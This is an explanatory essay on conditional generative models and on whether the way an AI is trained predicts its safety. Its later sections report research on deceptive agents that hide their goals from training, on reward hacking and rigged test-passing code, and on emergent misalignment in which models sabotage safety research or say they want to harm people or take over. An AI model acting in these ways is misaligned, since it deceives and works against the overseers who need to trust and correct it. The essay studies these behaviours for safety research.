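A generative model trained on unlabelled images learns P(x). If its developers give it each image's label as well, it learns P(x|y). The rest of the training can stay the same, so comparing the two versions shows how much the labels add. Researchers first made this comparison with images and later added labels to the training text of language models.

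### Generators that take a label

The first label-conditional generative adversarial network scored worse than the ordinary version. In *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets*, Mirza and Osindero (2014) gave the label to both the generator and the discriminator, so that the discriminator should reject even a convincing 3 if its label is 7. They used generated digits to estimate the log likelihood of real ones, which came to 132 for the conditional network and 225 for the ordinary one. They presented this as a proof of concept and expected better settings to close the gap.

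Two years later, labels looked much more useful. In *Conditional Image Synthesis With Auxiliary Classifier GANs* (2016), Odena, Olah and Shlens generated pictures in all 1,000 ImageNet categories, and in 84.7 percent of them the samples were about as varied as real photographs. In *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), Goodfellow reports that labels in almost any form make samples look dramatically better. He suggests that labels may help training find good parameters, or may only push samples towards the features that people notice.

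Researchers now usually measure image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID). They run real and generated images through a network trained to classify photographs, then compare the means and covariances of its internal features. For a single feature, FID is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. Lower scores are better. *Why Are Conditional Generative Models Better Than Unconditional Ones?* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2022) cites a large gap for one diffusion model, which scored 10.94 on ImageNet with labels and 26.21 without.

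### What ten bits can add

A label from 1,000 classes carries at most log₂ 1000 = 9.97 bits. If a model fits the data perfectly, giving it the label reduces its average loss per image by the information the label and image share, which is at most 9.97 bits. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, so the reduction is at most about 0.003 bits per number.

In *Conditional Image Generation with PixelCNN Decoders* (2016), van den Oord and colleagues added ImageNet labels to a network that predicts an image pixel by pixel. The labels barely changed the likelihood, but the samples looked much better. A model's loss on P(x) is therefore a poor guide to whether its images show recognisable objects.

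Bao and colleagues attribute the benefit to the model's limits. A generator with a label input acts like a mixture of generators, one for each label, and each has a simpler distribution to fit. In the two-hump example, suppose the model can represent only a single normal distribution. Without labels, the best fit has mean 0 and variance 5 and puts 35 percent of its samples between −1 and 1, where only 16 percent of the data lie. With labels, the same kind of model fits each hump exactly, and its loss falls by 1.16 bits. The drop is larger than the 1 bit the label contains because the model no longer has to cover both humps with one curve.

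Bao and colleagues prove that labels help whenever adjusting only the label-dependent part of the network is enough to make each class easier to fit than the whole dataset. They acknowledge that this condition is hard to check for real networks.

### Labels computed from the images

If labels help by dividing the data into simpler groups, the groups need not come from people. In *High-Fidelity Image Generation With Fewer Labels*, Lucic, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) tested this on BigGAN, the large adversarial network from *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (2018). They took features from a network trained to recognise rotations, used k-means to sort the images into clusters, and used the cluster numbers as labels. This improved FID by only about 10 percent. Fifty clusters worked best, with several kinds of object in each, and 500 clusters worked no better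 than no labels.

A few real labels helped far more. Lucic and colleagues trained a classifier on a small labelled share of ImageNet and used it to predict the remaining labels for the generator. With 5 percent of the labels, the classifier was right only half the time, but FID fell to 11.0. With 10 percent, it was right 63 percent of the time and FID was 9.0, close to the 8.4 of the fully labelled BigGAN. Adding the rotation task to the discriminator closed the remaining gap. Wrong predictions probably do limited harm because a classifier tends to confuse similar classes, for example by labelling a terrier as another breed of dog.

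By 2022 self-supervised features had improved. Bao and colleagues clustered features from a contrastive network into 1,000 groups, used the groups as labels, and got about three-quarters of the benefit of real labels on small ImageNet images. On CIFAR-10, ten clusters worked as well as the ten real categories. Clusters computed directly from pixels worked much worse, because each one contained many kinds of object.

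*Return of Unconditional Generation* (Li, Katabi and He, 2023) replaced the cluster number with a vector of 256 numbers. A contrastive network, trained without labels, computes a vector from each image. A small diffusion model learns the distribution of the vectors, and an image generator learns P(x|vector). To generate an image, the system samples a vector and then samples an image conditioned on it. By the chain rule, the two steps together still model P(x).

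The table gives FID scores on ImageNet. The rows use different image sizes, so only the scores within a row are comparable.

| Generator | No labels | Labels or vectors computed from the images | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN with clusters (2019) | about 25 | about 23 | 8.4 |
| Diffusion model with clusters (2022) | 6.44 | 3.94 | 3.08 |
| LDM-8 with vectors (2023) | 39.13 | 11.30 | 17.41 |
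| ADM with vectors (2023) | 26.21 | 6.24 | 10.94 |
| DiT-XL/2 with vectors (2023) | about 27 | 4.89 | 9.62 |

The vectors did better than human labels in all three generators that used them. A vector can hold far more than ten bits of information about an image, including differences between two photographs of the same breed of dog.

Later work simplified the method. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) generates images directly in a space of self-supervised features and reaches an FID of 4.96 without labels, compared with 30.68 for a similar network in an ordinary compressed space. *From Pixels, Without Pre-training* (2026) learns the features inside the generator instead of using a separate network, and reaches 4.20. Partial labelling has also become more effective. The method in *Semi-Supervised Conditional Diffusion via Label Augmentation* (2026) scored 2.13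 with a tenth of CIFAR-10's labels, compared with 1.68 for a model with all of them.

Although these generators were trained without labels, their FID scores still depend on ImageNet's labels, because FID uses features from a classifier trained on them. It is also unclear how well computed labels would work on pictures that nobody had selected by category, as ImageNet's were.

### Classifier-free guidance

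Most image generators since 2022 learn both P(x) and P(x|y) and combine them. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps, predicting at each step which part of the picture is noise. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) improved the resulting pictures with a separate classifier trained on noisy images. At each step, the classifier's gradient pushes the picture towards a higher P(y|x).

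Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, achieved a similar effect without the classifier. During training, they replace the label of a random 10 or 20 percent of the images with an empty one. The network then learns P(x|y) when it receives a label and P(x) when it receives the empty label. To generate a picture, they run the network both ways at every step and combine the results:

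noise = (1 + w) · (noise predicted with the label) − w · (noise predicted without it).

The number w is the guidance weight, and w = 0 gives the ordinary conditional model. The predicted noise is proportional to the gradient of the log density, with the sign reversed, so the formula is meant to produce samples from

P_w(x|y) ∝ P(x|y)^(1+w) / P(x)^w.

By Bayes' rule this is proportional to P(x|y) · P(y|x)^w. The implied classifier is the ratio P(x|y)/P(x), the same ratio that contrastive learning estimates.

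Suppose two images each have a probability of 0.4 under the label "dog". One shows a lawn with a dog in the distance, and its overall probability is 0.2. The other shows a dog's face, and its overall probability is 0.05. Without guidance, the model generates them equally often. At w = 1, their weights are 0.4²/0.2 = 0.8 and 0.4²/0.05 = 3.2, so the model generates the face 4 times as often as the lawn. At w = 2, it generates the face 16 times as often. If a tenth of all images have the label "dog", then P(dog|x) is 0.2 for the lawn and 0.8 for the face. Guidance therefore shifts generation towards images whose label is easy to recognise.

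Ho and Salimans measured the effect on 128-by-128-pixel ImageNet images. They used FID and the Inception score, which is high when a classifier is confident about each image and the images cover many categories.

| Guidance weight w | FID (lower is better) | Inception score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 0.1 | 4.53 | 106 |
| 0.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 1 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 4 | 21.53 | 421 |

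A little guidance improves both scores. More guidance makes the pictures easier to recognise but less varied, and strong guidance saturates their colours. At w = 1, the Inception score is already above the 233 that *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* gives for real photographs. A classifier recognises these pictures more easily than real ones, so they are no longer typical samples from P(x|y).

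Guidance also works with computed labels. It reduced FID from 3.44 to 2.15 for Li and colleagues' best generator, which used vectors in place of labels. The main drawback is slower generation, since the network has to run twice at every step.

### What guided samplers draw from

The formula for P_w describes guidance only approximately. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) proved this in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* with an example that can be solved exactly. In the example, all the data together are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 2, and the items with a given label have mean 0 and variance 1. Bradley and Nakkiran calculated the output of two standard samplers, DDPM (which adds fresh noise at each step) and DDIM (which does not).

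| Guidance weight w | Variance of P_w | Variance with DDPM | Variance with DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.13 |

Both samplers produce more concentrated samples than the formula implies. This happens because guidance combines the two distributions separately at every noise level. Combining two noisy distributions gives a different result from combining the clean ones and then adding noise, so the sampling steps don't produce P_w. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) finds a similar deviation, at every positive weight, in models that fill in hidden tokens instead of removing noise.

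Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, model a network's P(x) as a single normal distribution and its P(x|y) as several clusters around the same centre. Textbook pictures of guidance instead treat P(x) as the complicated distribution and P(x|y) as one simple part of it, but in practice a network's samples are much poorer without a label. In the paper's model, guidance multiplies each cluster's distance from the centre by 1 + w, so clusters at −3 and 3 would move to −9 and 9 at w = 2. Guidance also pulls the samples towards the one picture that the generator makes when it starts from zero noise, though only up to a limit. They found both effects in large pretrained image generators, which would explain why guided pictures exaggerate the features of their class and resemble each other.

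### Tagging text as good or bad

Labels can also mark which training text a language model should imitate. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak and colleagues automatically scored each sentence or line of the training data. They put a "good" tag before those that scored above a threshold and a "bad" tag before the rest, then trained the model to predict the next token as usual. To generate text, they start with the "good" tag, so the model samples from P(text | good). Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, applied after pretraining, approaches the same kind of conditional distribution.

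They tried this on three tasks: avoiding offensive language, avoiding personal details such as email addresses, and writing Python code that follows a style guide. Tagging reduced unwanted text by up to a factor of ten, even when they chose prompts to provoke it, and the models did about as well as ordinary models on other tasks. Tagging also worked much better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on the same kind of feedback.

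The tags only need to be roughly right. Suppose 100 of 1,000 sentences are bad, and the tagger catches 90 percent of them but also wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 900. It tags 10 bad sentences and 855 harmless ones as "good", so bad sentences make up 10/865, or about 1.2 percent, of the "good" group, compared with 10 percent of the full set. It tags 90 bad sentences and 45 harmless ones as "bad".

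The obvious alternative is to delete the 135 flagged sentences. The remaining 865 are the ones tagged "good", so with unlimited data, a perfect model would learn the same distribution from them as the tagged model learns for that tag. With limited data, tagging has an advantage because the model can still learn grammar and facts from the flagged sentences. This advantage grows with a stricter tagger. If the tagger catches 99 percent of the bad sentences and wrongly flags 20 percent of the others, bad text falls to 0.14 percent of what remains, but deletion now removes 180 harmless sentences.

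Deletion has an advantage when users control the tags. A model that has learned the tags accurately will write text that is two-thirds bad after the "bad" tag, and with no tag it may return to the original 10 percent. The researchers prevented their models from generating either tag, but anyone with a copy of the model can still type one.

Untagged text is also a problem for a model trained only on tagged sentences, because it differs from the training data. Korbak and colleagues think this partly explains why their tagged models predicted ordinary text slightly worse, and suggest that including some untagged sentences in training helps. Ho and Salimans drop labels at random during training for much the same reason, so that one network learns both the conditional and the marginal distribution.

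### Web addresses as labels

Most web pages already have an address that can serve as a label. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Gao and colleagues put the address in front of each document during pretraining, then left it out in the last part of training so that the model would also work without one. Pretraining reached the same performance on later tasks up to 33 percent faster. After training, adding a suitable address to the prompt could further improve the answers or reduce harmful ones. Gao and colleagues did not repeat their runs, which would have been expensive, and they don't know why the method works.

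One plausible reason is that a document's source helps predict its words. Suppose half of the pages that begin "Mercury is" are about astronomy and half are about chemistry, and the next words describe a planet on 90 percent of the astronomy pages and 10 percent of the chemistry pages. A model given each page's web address can learn these two probabilities separately. Without the address, it has to infer the source from the text, and its best prediction after "Mercury is" is 50 percent.

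The same reasoning suggests a weakness, because a model that always sees the address gets little practice at inferring the source. Rei Higuchi and colleagues tested this in 2025 using artificial languages and metadata that revealed their hidden rules. Training with metadata helped when the later prompt was long enough for the model to infer the rules and hurt when it was too short.

### Asking for bad behaviour during training

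Inoculation prompting applies a similar idea to supervised fine-tuning. Developers often have example responses that teach a useful skill together with an unwanted habit. They add a request for the habit to each training prompt and leave the request out when they use the model. They want the model to learn the habit only as a response to that request.

Two groups published the method in October 2025, in papers that share the main title *Inoculation Prompting*. Nevan Wichers and colleagues, whose paper is subtitled *Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment*, consider programming solutions that pass the given test but fail on other inputs. They leave the solutions unchanged and add an instruction to the training prompts that the code should work only on the provided test case. Across four settings, this reduced the unwanted behaviour without much loss of the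 intended skill.

Daniel Tan and colleagues began *Inoculation Prompting: Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time* (2025) with a toy case in which they fine-tuned a model on responses written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English.

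Both groups give reasons to think the request works by making the habit less surprising. Suppose a model would write a rigged solution 1 percent of the time unasked and 90 percent of the time when asked. If the log-odds of a rigged solution is the only parameter, the gradient for one rigged training example is 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 without the request and 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 with it, so the request cuts the first update to about a tenth of its size. This fits the advice of Wichers and colleagues to measure how strongly each candidate request elicits the habit before training, and to choose the strongest.

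The habit remains in the model, however. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on code with security flaws, which can make a model behave harmfully on unrelated topics. To inoculate the models, they trained them with the system prompt (an instruction that precedes the conversation) "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The inoculated models rarely behaved harmfully with no system prompt or with one that asked for helpfulness. The prompt "You are evil" easily brought the harmful behaviour back, and "You write insecure code" and even "You write secure code" did so to some degree.

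*Conditional misalignment* (2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, training eight models with different random seeds. These models also behaved harmfully under several system prompts, including a benign one. A test with no system prompt could therefore miss the problem.

This weakness follows from the training data. In classifier-free guidance, the network is trained on many images with an empty label, so the loss directly trains its behaviour when no label is given. In the insecure-code experiments, every example includes the malicious system prompt, so the loss constrains only P(response | prompt, malicious system prompt). The model's behaviour under any other system prompt depends on how it generalises.

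## Does the kind of training predict how safe a system is? 2016 to 2026

No training set covers every situation in which people will use a model, so its safety depends partly on how it behaves in situations that training didn't cover. For about a decade, researchers have debated whether the kind of training helps to predict that behaviour. Many hoped that a model trained only to predict data would be safer than one trained to earn rewards. This hope has some basis, but experiments on language models show that models trained by the same method can behave very differently, and that some kinds of misbehaviour can appear under more than one method.

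### Christiano's advice on unsupervised learning

In the mid-2010s, many AI researchers expected unsupervised learning to make AI much easier to control. A system that learned the structure of the world by itself might find the concepts people use, such as "human" or "good", and people could then use these to tell it what to do. Paul Christiano, who later helped develop the training of language models on human feedback, advised against counting on this in *Unsupervised learning and AI control*, an essay probably from 2016.

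Christiano's example is a system that learns to recognise scenes with people in them. If it learns from an annotator's labels, a more capable version will match those labels more closely, including the annotator's mistakes. An unsupervised system might instead learn which scenes actually contain people. But nobody knew how future unsupervised methods would work, so Christiano proposed treating them simply as good prediction and basing safety research on methods that train a system with feedback on its performance. For a vague concept such as "good", researchers can at least predict that a system trained with feedback will forecast more and more accurately what the annotator would call good.

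The essay also mentions that some methods learn representations without supervision and then need supervised fine-tuning to produce useful behaviour. Developers now build chatbots in a similar way. The optimists were partly right too, since people can instruct a language model in ordinary words. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) cites research that found internal features for traits such as secrecy and sycophancy, which are active when a model reads about people with those traits. When researchers artificially strengthened these features, the model's own answers became secretive or sycophantic. Pretraining can therefore produce human concepts, but a model with the concept of secrecy can use it to keep secrets as well as to recognise them.

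### Prediction without a reward

In 2019 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gave more specific reasons to prefer self-supervised learning. Reinforcement learning trains the whole system, including the channel through which it acts, so it can reinforce any output that raises the reward, such as flattery of the person who gives the reward. Self-supervised learning only compares predictions with hidden parts of the data. It produces a model of the world, and people can add a way of asking it questions after training, so training does not shape that part of the system.

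Self-supervised learning also needs no reward for a particular task. Training a question-answering system by reward requires someone to grade its answers, but nobody knows the answers to the most valuable questions. A self-supervised system can train on a journal article by predicting the outcome of an experiment, because the article contains the outcome. People could then ask it to complete the report of an experiment that nobody has run. One reader objected that if human writing on a topic is unreliable, a system that predicts it well will be unreliable on that topic too.

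By about 2021, Byrnes had largely given up this plan because, as *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* explains, an AI with the full range of human abilities would probably need reinforcement learning as well. A self-supervised world model could be one part of such an AI, but another part would use that model to make plans, and a proof that the world model was safe would be almost no evidence that the planner was. Byrnes had changed the forecast of what developers would build but still regarded prediction as the safer kind of training.

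### A simulator and its characters

Early discussions of AI safety mostly concerned agents, systems that choose actions to reach a goal. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, did not fit this description well. Depending on the prompt, it could write a smuggler's plans or a customs officer's, and it showed no overall preference for either. *Simulators* (2022), an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, proposed calling such a model a simulator and the characters it produces simulacra. The characters can have goals even if the simulator has none. Similarly, a model of P(x|spam) generates sales emails without having a goal of selling anything.

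The essay's main claim, the "prediction orthogonality thesis", is that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goals, and with any degree of skill up to the limit of the model's abilities. A better predictor must also predict the mistakes of foolish agents, so it doesn't have to simulate cleverer ones.

A second claim is that pretraining doesn't reward a model for steering the text. The next token always comes from the corpus, whatever the model predicted, so its output never becomes its input. If it did, the model could lower its loss by producing text that is easy to predict, such as one word repeated forever.

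This is a good reason to expect a base model to have no goals of its own, provided that the network learned to predict as intended. It is a weaker reason to expect the model to be safe, because a simulator's behaviour depends on its prompt, and we can't infer from the label "self-supervised" what prompts people will give it. For example, if someone prompts a model to simulate a criminal and connects it to an email account, its emails can do as much harm as a real criminal's.

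### What a predictor might be doing inside

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues question the assumption that training a model on prediction produces a predictor. They argue that if we know only that a model was good at a prediction task, we can't safely do anything with it, because it could behave in any way on unfamiliar inputs. The loss measures only the model's outputs, not how the model arrives at them.

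"Conditioning Predictive Models" lists nine things that might be going on inside a language model. They include a loose collection of heuristics, a model of the world that predicts what its data source would show, and a deceptive agent that predicts well only so that training won't change its real goal. It rules out four of the nine as unlikely in a model with human-level abilities, including the heuristics but not the deceptive agent.

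Even so, Hubinger and colleagues think that prediction is the easiest goal to instil reliably. If a model already contains a good description of the world, the goal of prediction requires little more than a rule to give high probability to whatever comes next in the data. The goal of satisfying human preferences also requires the model to specify those preferences, or at least where to find them in its description of the world. A deceptive model does not need to store this information, because it can store a simple goal of its own and work out what its trainers want to see whenever necessary.

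Suppose that each extra bit needed to specify a goal halves the chance that training will produce it. If a simple selfish goal takes 20 bits and human preferences take 50, training is 2³⁰ (about a billion) times more likely to produce the selfish goal. If prediction also takes 20 bits, it is as likely as the selfish goal.

These numbers are invented, and the real comparison is harder. A predictor also needs a rule for how the world turns into data, such as "whatever appears on these websites from 2015 to 2022". The paper compares this rule to a camera. Many rules fit the same training data but give different predictions in new situations, such as when a prompt describes a year after the data end. A deceptive agent also needs a camera, to tell how well it is achieving its own goal, and it isn't known which camera would be simpler. The paper also mentions that next-token prediction doesn't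 directly reward long-term planning, which a deceptive agent needs. But it adds that people plan for the long term, so a model that predicts people well must contain the machinery for such planning, which later training could put to other uses.

### When the predicted author is an AI

A model that really is a predictor can still be dangerous if it predicts something dangerous. The main concern in *Conditioning Predictive Models* is that a model may predict the output of other AI systems, perhaps without its users knowing. Suppose AI systems write a tenth of all research papers, and each of their papers is nine times as likely as a human one to be outstanding. Then half of all outstanding papers come from AI systems, and someone who prompts a predictor for an outstanding paper will get a prediction of an AI's work half the time. If that AI would hide a flaw in its paper, an accurate prediction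 will contain the hidden flaw.

The remedy is to prompt for text that only a trustworthy person would have written. But a prompt can include only what a reader would observe, such as a date or an author's name, and including these details doesn't make them true. If AI systems often publish under human names, adding a human name to the prompt doesn't rule out text written by an AI.

Hubinger and colleagues also consider whether a model is still a predictor after reinforcement learning. With a KL penalty, the ideal result is a conditional version of the base model, but training may not reach it. They describe two ways it could fail. Training might first produce the forecast of a helpful agent and then remove everything except that agent's planning machinery. Or the condition that describes the right kind of helpfulness might be so complicated that a simple deceptive agent is easier to learn.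 They consider it plausible but uncertain that the model remains a predictor, and suggest mixing ordinary pretraining into the reinforcement learning to make this more likely.

### Imitation and consequences

In 2025 and 2026 Byrnes returned to the difference between imitation and reinforcement learning. When pretraining shows a language model that the next letter is "a", the model becomes more likely to write "a" itself. *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) points out that this would be strange in a person. Someone who sees a stranger queue for ice cream learns what queueing leads to, but doesn't automatically start queueing. A language model turns what it observes directly into behaviour, so it copies people's ordinary decency along with their skills. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, so training a model not to lie can instead teach it to avoid getting caught.

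Feedback from people may not correct this. Suppose that after pretraining, 60 percent of a model's behaviour is decent, 2 percent only looks decent until an opportunity comes up, and 38 percent is incoherent or rude. Raters can remove the incoherent and rude behaviour, which leaves 97 percent real decency and 3 percent false, but the ratio between them is still 30 to 1. Byrnes expects reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers to make this ratio worse, because it selects for success by any means.

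How much this matters depends on how far such training reshapes a model. Byrnes puts the contribution of imitation at 99 percent and illustrates this with made-up probabilities that a model writes a certain difficult proof: 10⁻⁵⁰ before training, 0.1 percent after pretraining, 1 percent after training on feedback and 30 percent after training with checkable answers. On a logarithmic scale, pretraining adds 156 bits and the later stages add 8, so even on these figures pretraining's share is 95 percent rather than 99. The measure is also misleading for safety, because most of the 156 bits come from learning to write mathematics instead of random characters, and the difference between an honest proof and a rigged one may take only a few bits.

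*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) extends the argument to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. In Byrnes's view, language models will never go far beyond human data as long as they get their abilities mainly from imitation, so either another kind of AI will replace them or someone will find a way to take them further. Byrnes argues that in both cases the new abilities must come from selecting actions by their consequences, which makes a system ruthless by default.

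Readers replied that reinforcement learning is already a growing part of language-model training, so the estimate that it plays a small role may soon be out of date. They also asked why a system that starts by imitating people couldn't go on to pursue goals as people do, since people invent things by pursuing goals and most people are not ruthless. Byrnes answers with a thought experiment in which millions of language models spend centuries in a sealed box and must develop new sciences. Something must decide which new ideas to keep, and over time its influence would outweigh that of pretraining. This may be true, but it describes what happens after a very long time. To apply the argument to a model today, one would have to know how far the process has gone.

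### Selecting a persona

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic describe post-training (all the training after pretraining) as selecting a persona. A base model can write in the voice of many characters, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, which then answers users. To predict the effect of training on a response y to a prompt x, they ask what sort of character would say y in reply to x, because training makes the Assistant more like that character.

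Several observations support this. In one study, researchers trained a model on statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. In another test, researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a few words about hiding a secret goal. The model completed the sentence with "making paperclips", a stock example in writing about dangerous AI. It is hard to see how post-training could have rewarded this goal, but the model could easily have read about it in such writing.

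If post-training only selected a persona, the model should still act as a plain predictor when it writes text that isn't the Assistant's. Often it does. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a cat poem without the usual chat formatting, it continued the request as part of a programming notebook file. But Marks and colleagues also report a result that doesn't fit this prediction. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user tosses a coin to choose between two tasks, and let the model finish the user's sentence. When heads meant a question about dice and tails meant planning a mass poisoning, the model continued with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. The effect appeared across 50 versions of the prompt, which paired five tasks the model tends to choose with five it tends to avoid. The base model usually gave each side about 50 percent, as a good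 predictor of coin tosses should.

So post-training had changed the model's predictions about a coin as well as its picture of the Assistant. Marks and colleagues conclude that describing fine-tuning as pure conditioning is somewhat too strong. They also leave open whether a model can have goals that belong to no persona. For example, training to keep users engaged might teach a model to switch to whichever persona a user finds most engaging, even if none of the personas has that aim. Programs have learned chess by reinforcement learning alone, with no human games to copy, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't need a persona. Post-training grew considerably during 2025. Personas seemed to the researchers to remain just as useful for predicting behaviour, but they don't assume this will last.

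### Insecure code and the request for it

The best-known evidence on how fine-tuning generalises comes from Jan Betley and colleagues (2025). They used ordinary supervised fine-tuning to train GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code, without mentioning the security flaws. The model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. They called this emergent misalignment. It did not appear in a control experiment where the code was the same but the user asked for insecure code.

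The control is important because the targets were the same in both cases. Only the prompts differed, so the cause can't be the insecure code by itself. The persona account explains the difference as an application of Bayes' rule. Suppose the base model gives a 2 percent chance that the Assistant is malicious. A malicious programmer slips a flaw into half of all programs, and a conscientious one into 1 percent. One flawed program then raises the chance of malice to

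0.02 × 0.5 / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.01) = 0.51,

and a second one raises it to 0.98. If the user asks for flawed code, both kinds of programmer will supply it 90 percent of the time, say, and the chance of malice stays at 2 percent.

Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same broad misbehaviour after reinforcement learning on reasoning models. They looked for what had changed inside the models using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into features that people can often interpret. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", influenced the misbehaviour most and could be used to predict which models would show it. According to Marks and colleagues, the same feature is active when a model processes quotations from morally questionable characters. OpenAI adds that some of the misbehaving models wrote in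 their reasoning that they had a "bad boy persona".

Here supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning led to similar behaviour, so knowing which method the developers used wouldn't have helped to predict it. Wang and colleagues also used supervised fine-tuning to restore good behaviour, with a few hundred harmless examples.

### The same loss on different documents

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) showed in *Alignment Pretraining* that self-supervised pretraining can also produce models that behave very differently. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on about 550 billion tokens with the usual next-token loss. They trained one on ordinary web data. For another, they removed most text about AI, which meant discarding about 9 percent of the documents and repeating others to fill the gap. For the other two, they added synthetic documents about AI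 systems in high-stakes situations, amounting to about 1 percent of the data. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

The test had 4,174 questions. Each put an AI in a difficult position, such as designing its own successor, and offered one acceptable action and one that served the AI's own ends. Of the questions, 2,671 came from articles and similar sources, and the synthetic documents described situations like those in these questions. The other 1,503 were based on textbooks and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each base model chose the self-serving action.

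| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web data | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

All four models count as self-supervised, yet their rates of bad choices range from 6 to 51 percent. The good examples also affected answers to questions they didn't match, so the models had learned more than a list of answers. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. The rate of bad choices rose from 45 to 51 percent, which is closer to the 50 percent that random guessing would give, since the test presents the options in both orders. The rate did not rise on the unmatched questions.

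Part of the effect survived later training. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model pretrained on examples of good behaviour chose the bad action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. Surprisingly, the model pretrained on text about badly behaved AI now also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that clear early examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in later training.

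The good examples lowered average performance on seven tests of general ability by at most 4 percentage points, and most of the benefit remained when the researchers added the examples only in the last tenth of base-model training. But the researchers measured that benefit with a multiple-choice test, and a model that picks the right option may not act on it when it has tools and a long task. The safety examples in post-training mostly concerned misuse by people, such as requests for dangerous information. Post-training aimed at deception and power-seeking might have narrowed the gap between the models.

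### Cheating for reward

Both experiments so far used text that researchers had chosen for its content. In reinforcement learning, bad behaviour can arise without anyone supplying an example. In November 2025 Anthropic reported on models that had learned reward hacking, or earning the reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* summarises the result, saying that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination. When the researchers explicitly asked for cheating during training, the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The insecure-code control showed the same pattern with a different training method.

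### Four questions to ask about training

People who asked whether a system was supervised or unsupervised often wanted to know who chose the targets, whether the model trained on its own outputs, whether its score depended on the consequences of those outputs, and whether its predictions changed what it was predicting. The answers to these more specific questions are easier to connect with safety than the label "supervised" or "unsupervised" is.

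| | Base model | Assistant after supervised fine-tuning | Agent after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the targets? | Writers of the documents, and developers who selected them | Developers, through example responses | Nobody directly; developers chose the tasks and the scoring |
| Does it train on its own outputs? | Rarely | Only if the examples are its own | Yes |
| Does the score depend on consequences? | No | No, unless someone selected the examples by their success | Usually |
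| Do its outputs alter what comes next? | Not during training | Not during training | Yes, on tasks with several steps |

The choice of targets determines what a model can imitate. In the experiments on insecure code and on stories about AI, the model didn't train on its own outputs and nothing it wrote had consequences, but its behaviour still changed a great deal. A developer who selects documents for a base model is therefore making a safety decision, even if nobody labels them. Choosing prompts is also a safety decision, because the same code affected the model differently when the prompt asked for insecure code.

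A model trained on its own outputs can learn behaviour that nobody demonstrated. Suppose a coding model passes its tests honestly in 20 percent of attempts, and in one attempt out of 1,000 it rigs the tests and always passes. The developers keep the successful attempts, fine-tune the model on them and repeat. Each round multiplies the odds of rigging by five. If the honest attempts don't improve, the model rigs the tests in about three-quarters of its attempts after five rounds. Every step is supervised fine-tuning, so the danger comes from selecting the model's own attempts by whether they pass.

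Scores that depend on consequences can also reward tampering. Byrnes compares trial and error with ordinary backpropagation when a learning program happens to corrupt the memory that stores the correct answers, and its score goes up. Trial and error would repeat the tampering because it raised the score. Backpropagation calculates how the loss depends on the parameters through the program's intended steps alone. Tampering isn't one of those steps, so the calculation doesn't push the program to do it again, which gives some protection against tampering but doesn't guarantee it won't happen.

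A model scored only on accuracy can still change what it is predicting. Byrnes calls the usual training method "postdictive" because most training data are already fixed when a model sees them. The next word of an old book, for example, stays the same whatever the model predicts. But suppose a program forecasts whether share prices will rise or fall, and investors buy whenever it forecasts a rise. Suppose also that each price would rise half the time without their purchases and 80 percent of the time with them. A program that always forecasts a rise would be right 80 percent of the time without knowing anything about the companies. On recorded prices, which it cannot affect, it would be right only half the time. Byrnes suggests telling the program about the purchases so that it can learn why the price rose.

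A base model avoids this problem within a single training run, but not necessarily between runs. People publish what a model writes and what they think of it, and developers collect these pages to train the next model. A base model can therefore influence what its successors learn to predict, even if it was a passive predictor during its own training. Marks and colleagues report that information about earlier chatbots seems to influence the personas of current ones. Tice and colleagues call it "self-fulfilling misalignment" when stories about badly behaved AI make later models behave worse.

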